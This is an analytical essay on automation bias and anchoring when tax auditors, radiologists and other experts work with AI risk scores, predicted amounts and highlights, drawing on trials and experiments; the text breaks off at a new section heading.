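Radiologists who read mammograms work more like examiners, in that they look at a case and record whether something is wrong with it. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* points out that several countries have too few specialists to keep this up.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them look for cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study of a closely related version, identifies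 the software as Transpara 1.7.0. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, it rates each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, with about a tenth of examinations at each level, and marks suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions on the images. The equivalent in an audit would be a risk flag for the whole case and highlighted areas inside it.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a negative result, so the extra detections did not come with a higher rate of false alarms.

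Together with the interval cancer rates, the percentages imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and 5.0 without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the 1.4 additional cancers found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused trouble. The trial's clearest result is that radiologists found more cancers at screening with the software. It is less clear how many women the software spared from a cancer that screening had missed.

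The trial also gave radiologists the software's ratings and marks at the same time as it removed the second reader for many mammograms. The comparison therefore shows that the whole arrangement worked at least as well as double reading, with less work for radiologists, but not how much the marks contributed or how often radiologists missed a cancer because it was outside the marked areas. The nearest equivalent in taxation, a randomised trial of audits in Senegal, is mainly about how an office chooses its cases.

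### What an average gain can hide

A tool can raise the total number of correct findings and still make people less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. The numbers below are invented, but their totals roughly match the Swedish percentages.

| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 80 | 65 | 76 |
| Not marked | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 81 |

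Radiologists with the software find seven more cancers overall. They find eleven more of the cancers it marked but miss four more of those it did not, because they look less carefully where there is no mark. A researcher who sees only the total would conclude that the software helps and find no sign of bias. The students in Skitka's flying experiment also gave more correct responses overall with an aid, but made many more mistakes when it failed.

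If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and its output raises people's accuracy by *g* in those cases and lowers it by *l* in the rest, the net effect on accuracy is *ag* − (1 − *a*)*l*. In the table, *a* is 80%, *g* is about 14 percentage points and *l* is 20. The loss when the model is wrong is larger than the gain when it is right, but the model is right four times as often, so the net effect is positive. With the same *g* and *l*, the output would do more harm than good if the model marked fewer than about 59% of the cancers.

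People who would withhold the output reply that humans check cases mainly to catch what the model misses, and the "not marked" row shows the radiologists' success on those cancers falling by nearly half. They also object that the comparison leaves out radiologists who examine the image first and see the marks afterwards. That group might still find the nine unmarked cancers as well as 76 of the marked ones, for a total of 85. Neither the Swedish trial nor the Colorado one tested that order. Both are evidence that people do better with a model's output than without it, but they leave open whether people need it at the start.

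The hidden losses are probably worse in audits than in radiology. A cancer that radiologists miss often produces symptoms, so researchers can eventually count it, whereas unreported cash takings may never come to light. An office that shows flags to all its auditors could see its success rate on flagged returns improve for years without learning that its auditors had stopped finding anything else. Tax evaders, unlike tumours, can also adapt to the software. If they work out which lines of a return the model checks, they will move the false figures to other lines. The model will then miss a larger share of the errors, and auditors who still check those other lines will matter more.

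Those who favour showing the output early can accept most of this and still object to treating the two kinds of loss differently. In the table, withholding the marks would save four patients and lose eleven. Showing them later might save all fifteen, but only if radiologists have time for a second look and are willing to change their minds. A service short of radiologists may not manage a second look for every woman. Supporters of early output would rather show the marks from the start and have someone who can't see them read a random sample of the same images, to measure how many unmarked cancers the other readers miss.

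## The case for giving the model and the auditor separate tasks

Whether auditors see the model's output early or late, they have to combine its judgement with their own. Supporters of a third view think people do this so badly that offices should stop asking them to. If the model does some of the work and the auditor does the rest, nobody has to decide how to weigh a risk score against a mileage log. Blind review already separates the tasks partly, since the model helps choose the cases and the auditor decides them.

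### Three ways to divide an audit

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued in a July 2025 editorial that AI and radiologists should have separate tasks. They proposed three arrangements, which the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarised for its members in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

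In the AI-first arrangement, software completes a defined early step, such as assembling a patient's history from electronic records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In an audit, the model might match the caterer's bank deposits to invoices and sort the receipts, and the examiner would then judge whether the deductions are legitimate. The examiner no longer sees a risk score, but the model can still influence the audit. If it leaves out a bank account, the examiner may never ask about it. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol thought such systems would have to handle context substantially better before hospitals could use them widely.

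In the doctor-first arrangement, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the software drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In an audit, the examiner would settle the van deduction, and the model would then calculate the tax and draft the letter. Unlike in an unguided review, the model never assesses the finding, so the examiner has no suggestion to resist but also gets no help with anything the model could have detected.

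Rajpurkar and Topol preferred to divide whole cases, sending some to software alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both. The software might clear normal scans, or its risk rating might determine how many radiologists read each scan, as in the Swedish mammography trial. A tax office could let a model accept simple returns that match the records of employers and banks, and have examiners check the returns of cash businesses. Offices already do something like this when they examine only high-scoring returns, because a return that nobody opens is in effect accepted as filed.

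The editorial makes an argument and does not report a trial, and its authors called for pilot programmes to test the argument. Rajpurkar also has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded a radiology AI company, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

People and software make different mistakes. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review article, people miss things when they are tired or distracted, while software tends to fail on unfamiliar cases or where context matters. This difference is often used to argue for dividing the work, but it is a better reason to have both check the same case. In the earlier notation, a model and an auditor who both check a batch of files catch *m* + (1 − *m*)*q* of the errors. If the model checks the files alone, the office misses the (1 −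 *m*)*q* that the auditor would have caught. Dividing cases is therefore a good idea only if the office can tell in advance which cases the model gets right, or if the auditor's time is more useful elsewhere.

### Radiologists who counted evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that experts combine judgements badly. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, and sometimes they saw a model's estimate, based only on the X-ray, of the probability that a condition was present. The researchers treated the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, so accuracy here means agreement with those experts.

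The model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the model's but made them no more accurate on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better when the model gave a condition a very low probability and worse when its estimate was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

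To explain this, the researchers measured how much weight radiologists gave to each source. They worked in odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and fitted this equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the model's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the model's estimate would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who correctly combines two independent sources has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists had a *d* of 0.88 and a *b* of only 0.26.

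Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, and the model's output is nine times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the two judgements are independent, the right answer is about 69%. With the measured weights, the radiologist would say 34%, which is much too low because it under-relies on the model.

But the radiologist's and the model's estimates come from the same X-ray. If the model's estimate reflects only a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, it adds no information, and the right answer is still 20%, not 34%. The equation fitted the data best when the researchers assumed that radiologists ignored this overlap altogether.

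Ignoring the overlap can move people in the wrong direction. An estimate of 30% may be high for a rare condition but low for an X-ray with the kind of shadow the radiologist has noticed. The estimate should then make the radiologist less suspicious, but a radiologist who compares it only with the average patient's risk will become more suspicious. The researchers calculated that the estimate was misleading in this way in 22.5% of readings, and seeing it made those readings less accurate. An examiner could make a similar mistake with the caterer by noticing that the van costs are high for the income and then treating the model's flag on the same line as a second reason for suspicion.

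Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, using airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, as their main example. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing the condition. If a miss cost less than $100, the model should decide almost every case. If it cost much more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the model's estimate. When the model was confident that the condition was absent, its estimate helped radiologists, but the model alone did better still.

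These are calculations, and no radiologist worked under this division. They also assume that radiologists would read an X-ray the same way if they knew the model had passed it on to them. In practice, an examiner who gets only the cases a model couldn't settle knows from receiving a file that the model couldn't settle it. The average also hides variation, since 48% of the radiologists did improve with the model's help.

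*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this kind of division with online participants who judged whether statements were true. The model decided the cases where it was confident, and people decided the rest. Accuracy was about the same whether or not those people saw the model's estimate. But when people had to decide every case, they did significantly better with the estimate than without it. If an office can't let software close cases, perhaps because the law requires human oversight, this experiment is a reason to show auditors the model's output.

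In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies, suggested another way to divide the work. Developers could train models to focus on information that people are not already using. A benefits office might have a model that ignores the content of each claim and looks only for links between claims, such as a shared bank account. A caseworker could then reasonably treat its output as separate evidence.

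### Property values in Dakar

The Dakar experiment is closer to auditing, because it took place in a working tax administration. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied Senegal's first digital property tax census, which covered 94 neighbourhoods with over 41,600 properties. They randomly assigned half the neighbourhoods to the existing method, in which officials visited each property and estimated its rental value, the basis of the tax. In the other half, officials entered 18 features they could see from outside, such as the type of wall cladding. An algorithm combined these with the property's location and its built area, measured from satellite images, to predict the rental value. In these neighbourhoods, the researchers also applied a simpler algorithm that used none of the officials' entries.

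Researchers compared three ways of valuing property against licensed assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. When officials estimated the value themselves, the average error was about 8.5 million CFA francs per property. The error was 45% lower with an algorithm that used officials' entries and 56% lower with one that did not.

The officials supplied inputs, but the tablet did not show them the predicted value, so they had no figure to approve or adjust. The experiment therefore tests the effect of replacing officials' judgement with an algorithm. It does not test anchoring, and it cannot show whether officials would have done better or worse if they had seen the prediction.

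It does show that a division of work can assign people the wrong tasks. Officials and assessors agreed on the type of cladding for only 14% of properties. If the first algorithm had used the assessors' entries instead of the officials', its average error would have fallen from 4.7 million francs to 2.7 million, below the simpler algorithm's 3.7 million. The features were useful, but temporary staff with four days' training could not record them reliably. The simpler algorithm also relied on people, because it used assessors' counts of floors. A version without those counts still beat the officials, but by a smaller margin.

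Officials did worst on expensive properties, valuing the typical one in the top fifth at 23% of the assessors' figure. When the researchers showed them a photograph of an expensive property, with no owner present to offer a bribe, their average estimate was 31% of its value. The researchers concluded that the officials mostly lacked knowledge and were not colluding with owners.

On the cheapest fifth of properties, the simpler algorithm was more accurate overall than officials but more likely to overvalue, which can mean too large a bill for a poor household. Officials valued the typical property in this group at 83% of the assessors' figure, while the algorithm valued it at 124%. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overvaluation could leave the cheapest fifth to officials and use the algorithm for the rest. The office would have to predict which properties belong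 in that fifth, and would miss 17% of them.

The researchers think officials did relatively well on cheap properties partly because of what they learned on their visits, but their evidence for this is weak. The officials' disadvantage in accuracy was, if anything, larger among cheap properties where the official had met the owner than among cheap properties in general, although the two estimates use different statistical controls.

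Replacing people with a model works best when they have little information that the model lacks. Adding the Dakar officials' valuations to the algorithm's inputs barely improved its accuracy. The radiologists' judgements, however, would have produced better diagnoses than the model alone if properly combined with its output. An examiner who has audited restaurants for twenty years is probably more like the radiologists in having information the model lacks. Knebelmann and colleagues mention another study in Senegal, in which highly skilled tax officials did better than a data-driven process at choosing whom to audit.

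### Cases that no person examines

If the model closes a case by itself, someone still has to answer for the result. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) compares three forecasts for 2035. In all three, software handles more routine scans while radiologists remain accountable. In one, radiologists are legally responsible for AI-processed reports issued under their names, which leaves open which radiologist should answer for a given report, and under what conditions. A signature from someone who never looked at the image provides a person to blame but doesn't add a check. When a model wrongly accepts a tax return, the obvious person to hold responsible is the manager who approved the model and its threshold, but that manager may have left by the time anyone finds the error.

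Taxpayers can challenge some of these decisions. According to Knebelmann and colleagues, Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that individual inspections could override property values that the authorities had calculated by formula. In Dakar, owners visited the tax office, complained or appealed over about 4% of properties. After adjusting for the size of the bill, the researchers found that these responses were no more common when the algorithm had valued the property than when officials had. There could still be many errors, because an owner whose house the algorithm undervalued has no reason to object.

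*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used hospital data to examine how radiologists worked with software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results and diagnosed a clot in the other 3%. If the software had cleared negative scans by itself, nobody would have made those diagnoses, though some of them may have been wrong. In 54% of later scans, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot. This could mean either that treatment had worked or that there had never been a clot.

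An office can look for such errors with control cases drawn from those the model closed, but it may need many control cases. If 1% of closed returns contain a serious error, a sample of 300 will contain three on average. If the error rate doubles, the average rises to six, but about one sample in seven will still contain three or fewer. The office could then easily conclude that the error rate had not changed, even if its examiners found every error in the sample.

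Model drift could double the error rate in this way. A model can safely close the cases where it is confident only while its confidence matches its accuracy, and it may stay just as confident after becoming less accurate. In Dakar, the researchers rebuilt the simpler algorithm using only valuations from outside the neighbourhoods it had to value. Its average error rose from 3.7 million francs to 6.2 million, and was no longer significantly lower than the officials'. The rebuilt algorithm also had less precise information about location, which explains part of the increase. But an office could have a similar problem if it kept using old valuations while rents rose faster in some neighbourhoods than in others.

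If the model gets better, the office may have little reason to divide the cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model in their fact-checking experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026. The best division would then send far fewer cases to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. A tax office in that position would need examiners mainly to check the model's work, and they would have to stay good at judging ordinary returns they no longer handled every day.

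## Do predicted amounts pull the auditor's own figure?

An examiner who sees a predicted adjustment of $9,000 on screen may move their own estimate toward it. Officials in Dakar could not do this because the tablet never showed them the algorithm's valuation. Researchers have studied for more than forty years how seeing a number affects auditors' estimates, but most of those numbers came from clients or experimenters rather than models.

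### Fraud in how many firms?

Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, tested whether auditors weigh evidence as probability theory requires or start from a convenient number and adjust it. In their best-known question, some auditors first said whether executives commit significant fraud at more or fewer than 10 in every 1,000 audit clients of the biggest accounting firms. Others were asked about 200 instead. Both groups then estimated the true number. According to the textbook chapter *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, the auditors who had considered 10 gave estimates about a third as large as the other group's.

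Bazerman, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, describes using a version of the question in class. There the low number roughly halves the estimates, and most people claim it had no effect on them.

The auditors may have had a reason to move their estimates toward the number in the question. Someone who asks whether fraud exceeds 200 in 1,000 presumably doesn't think the number absurd, so it could serve as a hint. Collins (2025) makes this point about a similar question on Elvis Presley's age at death in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman avoided the problem by spinning a wheel to get the number, which gave people no reason to treat it as a hint. They had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. People who saw 10 put the percentage of African countries in the United Nations at 25 on average, and people who saw 65 put it at 45.

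The fraud question also gave auditors no file to examine, and nobody knows its right answer. An auditor with a set of accounts has more evidence to use.

### The client's own figure

The figure that auditors most often see too early is the client's own, which they are supposed to test. In *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments* (1982), Kinney and Uecker gave experienced audit staff two kinds of task. In one, the auditors judged whether a client's recorded figures looked plausible. In the other, they used a sample of transactions to judge how often a client's controls had failed. The results of both were consistent with anchoring. For the first task, the researchers pointed to the importance of forming an expectation without considering the client's books. For the second, they presented a way to make the judgement that reduced anchoring, and the US accounting profession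 used those results to write its standard on audit sampling.

Several later experiments confirmed that auditors who see the client's unaudited balance form expectations closer to it. In one by Biggs and Wild, this happened regardless of how much information the auditors had about earlier years. Printing last year's adjustment beside a model's prediction might therefore do little to reduce the prediction's influence.

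These studies mostly stopped once the auditors had given an expectation. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, followed auditors through to a conclusion. Their participants were 59 senior auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, who averaged about four years of experience. Everyone received three years of audited accounts and estimated a manufacturer's gross profit for the current year. A randomly chosen 31 also saw the client's reported profit of $20.0 million, which was $1 million too high because managers had not adjusted the planned costs of their products to match actual costs. The company's past growth and margins implied a profit of between $18 million and $18.8 million.

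Auditors expected $19.7 million on average if they had seen the client's figure and $18.1 million if they had not. If the first group would otherwise have averaged $18.1 million too, seeing the client's figure moved their average about 85% of the way towards that figure.

Next, all the auditors saw the client's figure and learned that their manager wanted them to investigate the increase. They received five possible causes and the results of an audit test for each. Two causes were innocent, such as cheaper raw materials, and three were errors. Of the 28 auditors who had formed an expectation without the client's figure, 15 identified the right cause. Only four of the 31 who had seen the figure early did so, and about two thirds chose an innocent cause. Both groups had the same evidence, so seeing the figure early seems to have changed how auditors interpreted that evidence.

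Seeing the client's figure did not move the auditors' average expectation further from the truth. The true profit was about $19.0 million, so the group that saw the figure was about $0.7 million too high, and the other group was about $0.9 million too low. But an auditor forms an expectation to compare it with the client's figure, and seeing that figure first weakened this test. Auditors who had not seen it were $1.9 million away from it on average, a gap that needs explaining. Those who had seen it were only $0.8 million away, which is less than the error they were supposed to find.

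An office that shows auditors a predicted amount should therefore decide whether it mainly wants the most accurate figure or a check on the model. Some movement towards a good model's prediction can make the auditor's figure more accurate, but it also hides the disagreements that a check is meant to find.

The size of the effect may differ in practice, because Pike and colleagues imposed no deadline, supplied the possible causes, and left out the supervisor who would normally review the work. But other evidence also suggests that auditors anchor. Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021), in *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, found anchoring among 85 auditors in Switzerland who did simplified tasks. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors’ Assessment of Client Risk*, a conference paper, found signs of it in records of real audits, though it studied auditors' judgments of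 client risk, not the amounts of corrections.

### Two ways to measure the pull

The anchoring index compares two groups that see different numbers:

anchoring index = (high group's average estimate − low group's average estimate) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. The index can be low even when the effect looks large. If Joyce and Biddle's two groups had averaged 15 and 45 frauds per 1,000 firms, one estimate would be three times the other, but the index would be only 30/190, or 0.16, because the anchors were far apart.

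Expertise offers limited protection against anchoring. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale had estate agents inspect a house and value it after reading a booklet that gave either a low or a high asking price. The anchoring index was 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for business students with no property experience.

A later experiment used scores from COMPAS, software that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Online workers read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida and rated the risk that each posed. One group saw COMPAS scores that the researchers had lowered by three points, and the other saw scores raised by three, within the limits of a scale that ended at 10. The workers' own ratings averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second.

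The displayed scores were at most six points apart, so the index was at least 2.08/6, or 0.35. The researchers reported 0.57, which is hard to reconcile with the averages unless many defendants had scores near the ends of the scale, which left no room for a full three-point change. Even an index of 0.35 shows how simple deliberate steering could be, because the researchers changed people's assessments by altering one number on a screen, without changing the facts about each defendant.

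A shift in a rating doesn't always change a decision. In an earlier experiment with the same 40 profiles, other workers saw the genuine COMPAS scores and made yes-or-no predictions about reoffending. They were right 51.0% of the time, compared with 54.2% for workers who saw no scores, a difference that could easily be chance. The software alone was right 65% of the time. Similarly, when researchers gave 191 Iowa physicians an irrelevant number, the physicians' average estimate of the chance of a blood clot in the lung was 23% after a low number and 53% after a high one, but their choice of treatment did not differ. Auditors determining an amount have less of this protection, because the estimate itself goes on the form.

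The other measure, weight of advice, follows one person from a first estimate to a final one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an examiner first estimates that a business left $100,000 of income off its return. The model then predicts $160,000, and the examiner settles on $130,000. The examiner has moved $30,000 of the $60,000 gap between the first estimate and the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. An examiner who ignored the prediction would have a weight of 0, and one who adopted it would have a weight of 1. A negative weight means the examiner moved away from the prediction.

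The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the model had predicted $101,000 and the examiner had then found another $5,000 in the bank records, the weight would be 5, although the prediction had nothing to do with the change. If the model had predicted exactly $100,000, the weight would be undefined.

If everyone gives the advice the same weight *w*, the anchoring index is also *w*, because the average estimates of two similar groups shown different advice will differ by *w* times the gap between the two pieces of advice. An office can therefore estimate the pull without asking for a first estimate, as long as it can show different figures to different auditors.

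### When moving towards the model is right

Neither measure distinguishes bias from reasonable use of the model's prediction. A number from a wheel of fortune should not affect someone's estimate of the membership of the United Nations, but an examiner should probably give some weight to a model trained on thousands of audited returns. An examiner who ignored the model would show no anchoring but might be less accurate.

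How much weight it deserves depends on how large its errors are compared with the auditor's. Let *A* be the variance of the auditor's errors, meaning the average of their squares, and let *M* be the variance of the model's. Suppose that neither is too high or too low on average, and that their errors are independent. If the auditor gives the model a weight *w*, the final figure has an error variance of

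(1 − *w*)²*A* + *w*²*M*

Raising *w* reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two changes balance, which happens when (1 − *w*)*A* = *wM*. The best weight on the model is therefore

*w* = *A* / (*A* + *M*)

The table applies this to an auditor whose typical error, the square root of the variance, is $20,000 when working alone.

| Model's typical error | Best weight on the model | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.5 |
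|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.8 | $8,900 | $11,200 |
| $20,000 | 0.5 | $14,100 | $14,100 |
| $40,000 | 0.2 | $17,900 | $22,400 |

If the model is as accurate as the examiner, the examiner who moved from $100,000 to $130,000 chose the best answer. If the model's typical error is half the examiner's, the best answer was $148,000, and the examiner moved too little. If the model's typical error is twice the examiner's, the best answer was $112,000, and moving halfway to the model's figure made the examiner less accurate than ignoring the model would have.

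Under these assumptions, moving halfway towards the model's figure improves on the auditor's own figure unless the model's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the auditor's. This is a good reason not to describe every shift towards a model as a failure of judgement.

These assumptions favour the model, however. An auditor and a model that read the same misleading invoice may be wrong in the same direction. If *C* is the covariance of their errors, which is positive when they tend to err together, the best weight becomes (*A* − *C*)/(*A* + *M* − 2*C*). If the model in the bottom row, with a typical error of $40,000, has errors that correlate at 0.5 with the auditor's, the best weight falls from 0.2 to zero. Any movement towards the prediction then makes the auditor's figure less accurate on average.

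Consistent bias is more serious because it doesn't cancel out over many cases. The share of any tampering that passes into examiners' findings equals the weight they give the model. If a manager adds $20,000 to every prediction and examiners keep giving predictions a weight of 0.5, the average finding rises by $10,000. Each examiner may still be using a rule that was right for the original model, and no single finding has to look strange.

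### Were the participants biased or misled?

Researchers disagree about how to apply this reasoning to experiments. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues proposed that anchoring stops people from improving on AI. Collins criticizes their two experiments, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class.

In the first, the workers practised on 15 students and saw the right answer each time. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure, but its real accuracy on new cases was 66.5%. The researchers reversed eight of its predictions in the 36 test cases, which reduced its accuracy on those cases to 58%. Workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each case, and those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed predictions. Rastogi and colleagues interpreted this as evidence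 that time helps people adjust away from an anchor.

Collins objects that people who follow a model they believe to be 85% accurate are using the information they have. Some arithmetic supports this. If a worker is right 60% of the time alone, and the worker's errors are independent of the model's, a model with 85% accuracy is right in 79% of their disagreements, so the worker should usually defer to the model. At the true accuracy of 58%, the model is right in only 48% of disagreements, so the workers' mistake was believing the researchers' figure of 85%.

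He also questions whether the experiment measured adjustment. A worker can only agree or disagree with a pass-or-fail prediction, so someone who starts from the model's answer and adjusts too little looks the same as someone who accepts it unless there is a clear reason not to. The statistical evidence that time mattered was weak, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

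For the second experiment, the researchers trained the model without three facts that the workers could see, including how long each student studied. They again described it as 85% accurate, although it was right about 60% of the time. Workers who saw its predictions did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong but better when it was right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Rastogi and colleagues emphasised the loss. Collins replies that workers could have avoided the loss only by ignoring the model, which would also have meant giving up the gain.

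Collins argues that people more often move too little towards a model's figure than too much. In a forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, some people chose to use a model and could then change ten of its forecasts. Collins reanalysed the data and found that their changes made the forecasts worse. He also cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 studies and found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone.

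Collins has the better argument about whether the workers were irrational. But an audit office has to care about wrong findings even when nobody is to blame for them. An office that tells examiners how accurate a model was last year, and doesn't check again after the law changes, puts them in much the same position as Rastogi's workers. Measuring the model's current accuracy and telling examiners the result is a better remedy than asking them to try harder to resist the model.

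### Counting tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) directly measured how AI predictions pull professionals' numerical estimates. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts first worked without AI, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

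The experts were more accurate with the software. Without a countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with one it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The researchers estimated how much weight the experts gave the software by fitting an equation that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI prediction. The weight on the prediction was 0.44 overall, 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. In a separate comparison, experts also relied on the software more when they had to hurry. Experts with more years in the profession relied on it less, which would help them when the software was wrong and hurt them when it was right.

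Rosbach and colleagues call the overall weight a moderate anchoring effect. They compare it with 0.5, which other researchers consider rational for independent, well-meant advice, and with the 0.3 or so that people typically give to advice. Under the best-weight formula, 0.5 is right only when the person's and the adviser's errors are the same size. In this experiment, the software was very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest, so no fixed weight would have suited both groups of images.

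The experts seemed to tell good predictions from bad ones to some extent. They gave the prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference may have arisen because the experts moved towards the truth on their own, which would make good predictions look more influential than they were. No group repeated the task without the software, so this effect can't be separated out. Suppose the true figure is 60%, an expert first estimates 40%, and the software predicts 60%. A fresh look two weeks later might have led the expert to 50% anyway, which would count as a weight of 0.5 even if the expert had ignored the prediction.

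The average error also doesn't show how the software affected decisions based on the estimates. The researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the software's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38, even though the software made the estimates more accurate on average.

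The researchers report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is the 38 harmful switches divided by all assisted estimates, including the many in which the software was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate must have been higher among estimates where the expert started out right and the software was wrong. But some experts might have switched from right to wrong on a second look even without the software.

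The countdown did not make harmful switches more common; there were 19 in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much.

Audits have similar thresholds. If a tax agency charges a penalty once understated income passes a certain amount, a model could bring examiners' figures closer to the truth on average and still put more taxpayers on the wrong side of that threshold. An office that tests a predicted amount should count the taxpayers put on the wrong side as well as measure the average error.

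### Predicted amounts in real audits

None of these experiments showed auditors a model's predicted amount for a case whose correct amount the researchers knew. Pike and colleagues used a client's figure, which auditors have a professional duty to doubt. Commerford and Holman gave audit managers evidence from an AI system about the size of a reserve, but the case had no correct amount. The pathologists estimated a number while another was on the screen, but they could not calculate the correct one, as an auditor can by adding up receipts.

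The pull probably depends largely on how far the file determines the amount. If the caterer claims $12,000 for the van and has receipts for $8,000, an examiner who adds them up should disallow $4,000 whatever the model predicts. A predicted disallowance of $9,000 could still lead the examiner to question receipts they would otherwise have accepted. But the examiner has to estimate unreported cash takings from things like food purchases and typical prices, and each assumption leaves room to move towards the model's figure. An experiment would probably understate the pull if it tested only documented expenses like the van, or overstate it if it tested only estimates like the cash takings.

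The direction of the error may matter as well. Taxpayers rarely challenge a figure that is too low, so an examiner has less reason to look for support before following a low prediction. Following it also lets the examiner close the file sooner. If examiners give more weight to low predictions than to high ones, even a model that is right on average will reduce the tax they assess. Experiments with pathologists and online workers can't show this effect, because nobody challenges their answers.

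A tax agency could test this with closed cases in which an appeal or a full examination had settled the amount. It would give the files to examiners who had never seen them and randomly show each examiner no prediction, an accurate one, or one that was too high or too low by a known sum. The group without a prediction would show how accurate examiners are without the model, and the altered predictions would show how much of the added error ends up in examiners' findings. Some examiners should also assess the same file twice without a prediction, so that the agency can separate the model's influence from changes examiners would make anyway. If the software normally pre-fills the examiner's form with the predicted amount, the test should leave the form blank, because examiners may keep a pre-filled figure to save effort.

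## Do highlighted areas draw attention away from the rest of the case?

When a model highlights areas of a case, an auditor who is short of time may treat the rest as though somebody had already checked it. Highlights carry this risk even though they leave the auditor to decide whether anything is wrong in the marked area, which makes them seem safer than a predicted amount.

### What a missing mark is worth

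Suppose a ledger has 1,000 entries, 50 of them wrong. Software marks 100 entries, including 40 of the wrong ones. A marked entry then has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with about 1.1% for an unmarked entry and 5% for an entry picked at random from the whole ledger. It makes sense to check the marked entries first, but an auditor who stops there will miss the other ten errors.

If the accounting rules change and the software marks only 20 of the 50 errors, along with the same 60 correct entries, an unmarked entry has a 3.3% chance of being wrong. The lack of a mark is now much weaker evidence that the entry is correct, but the entry looks the same on the screen.

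A wrong mark can lead to a commission error, but an examiner can correct it by checking the marked item, such as a deduction, against the records. A missing mark can lead to an omission error and is harder to correct, because the examiner would have to check everything the software left unmarked to find it. Some errors, such as unreported cash takings, have no line on the return for the software to mark.

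Removing marks is a useful way to steer an audit, because an auditor may question a mark that looks odd but has no reason to ask about one that a manager has removed.

### Sixty mammograms, read twice

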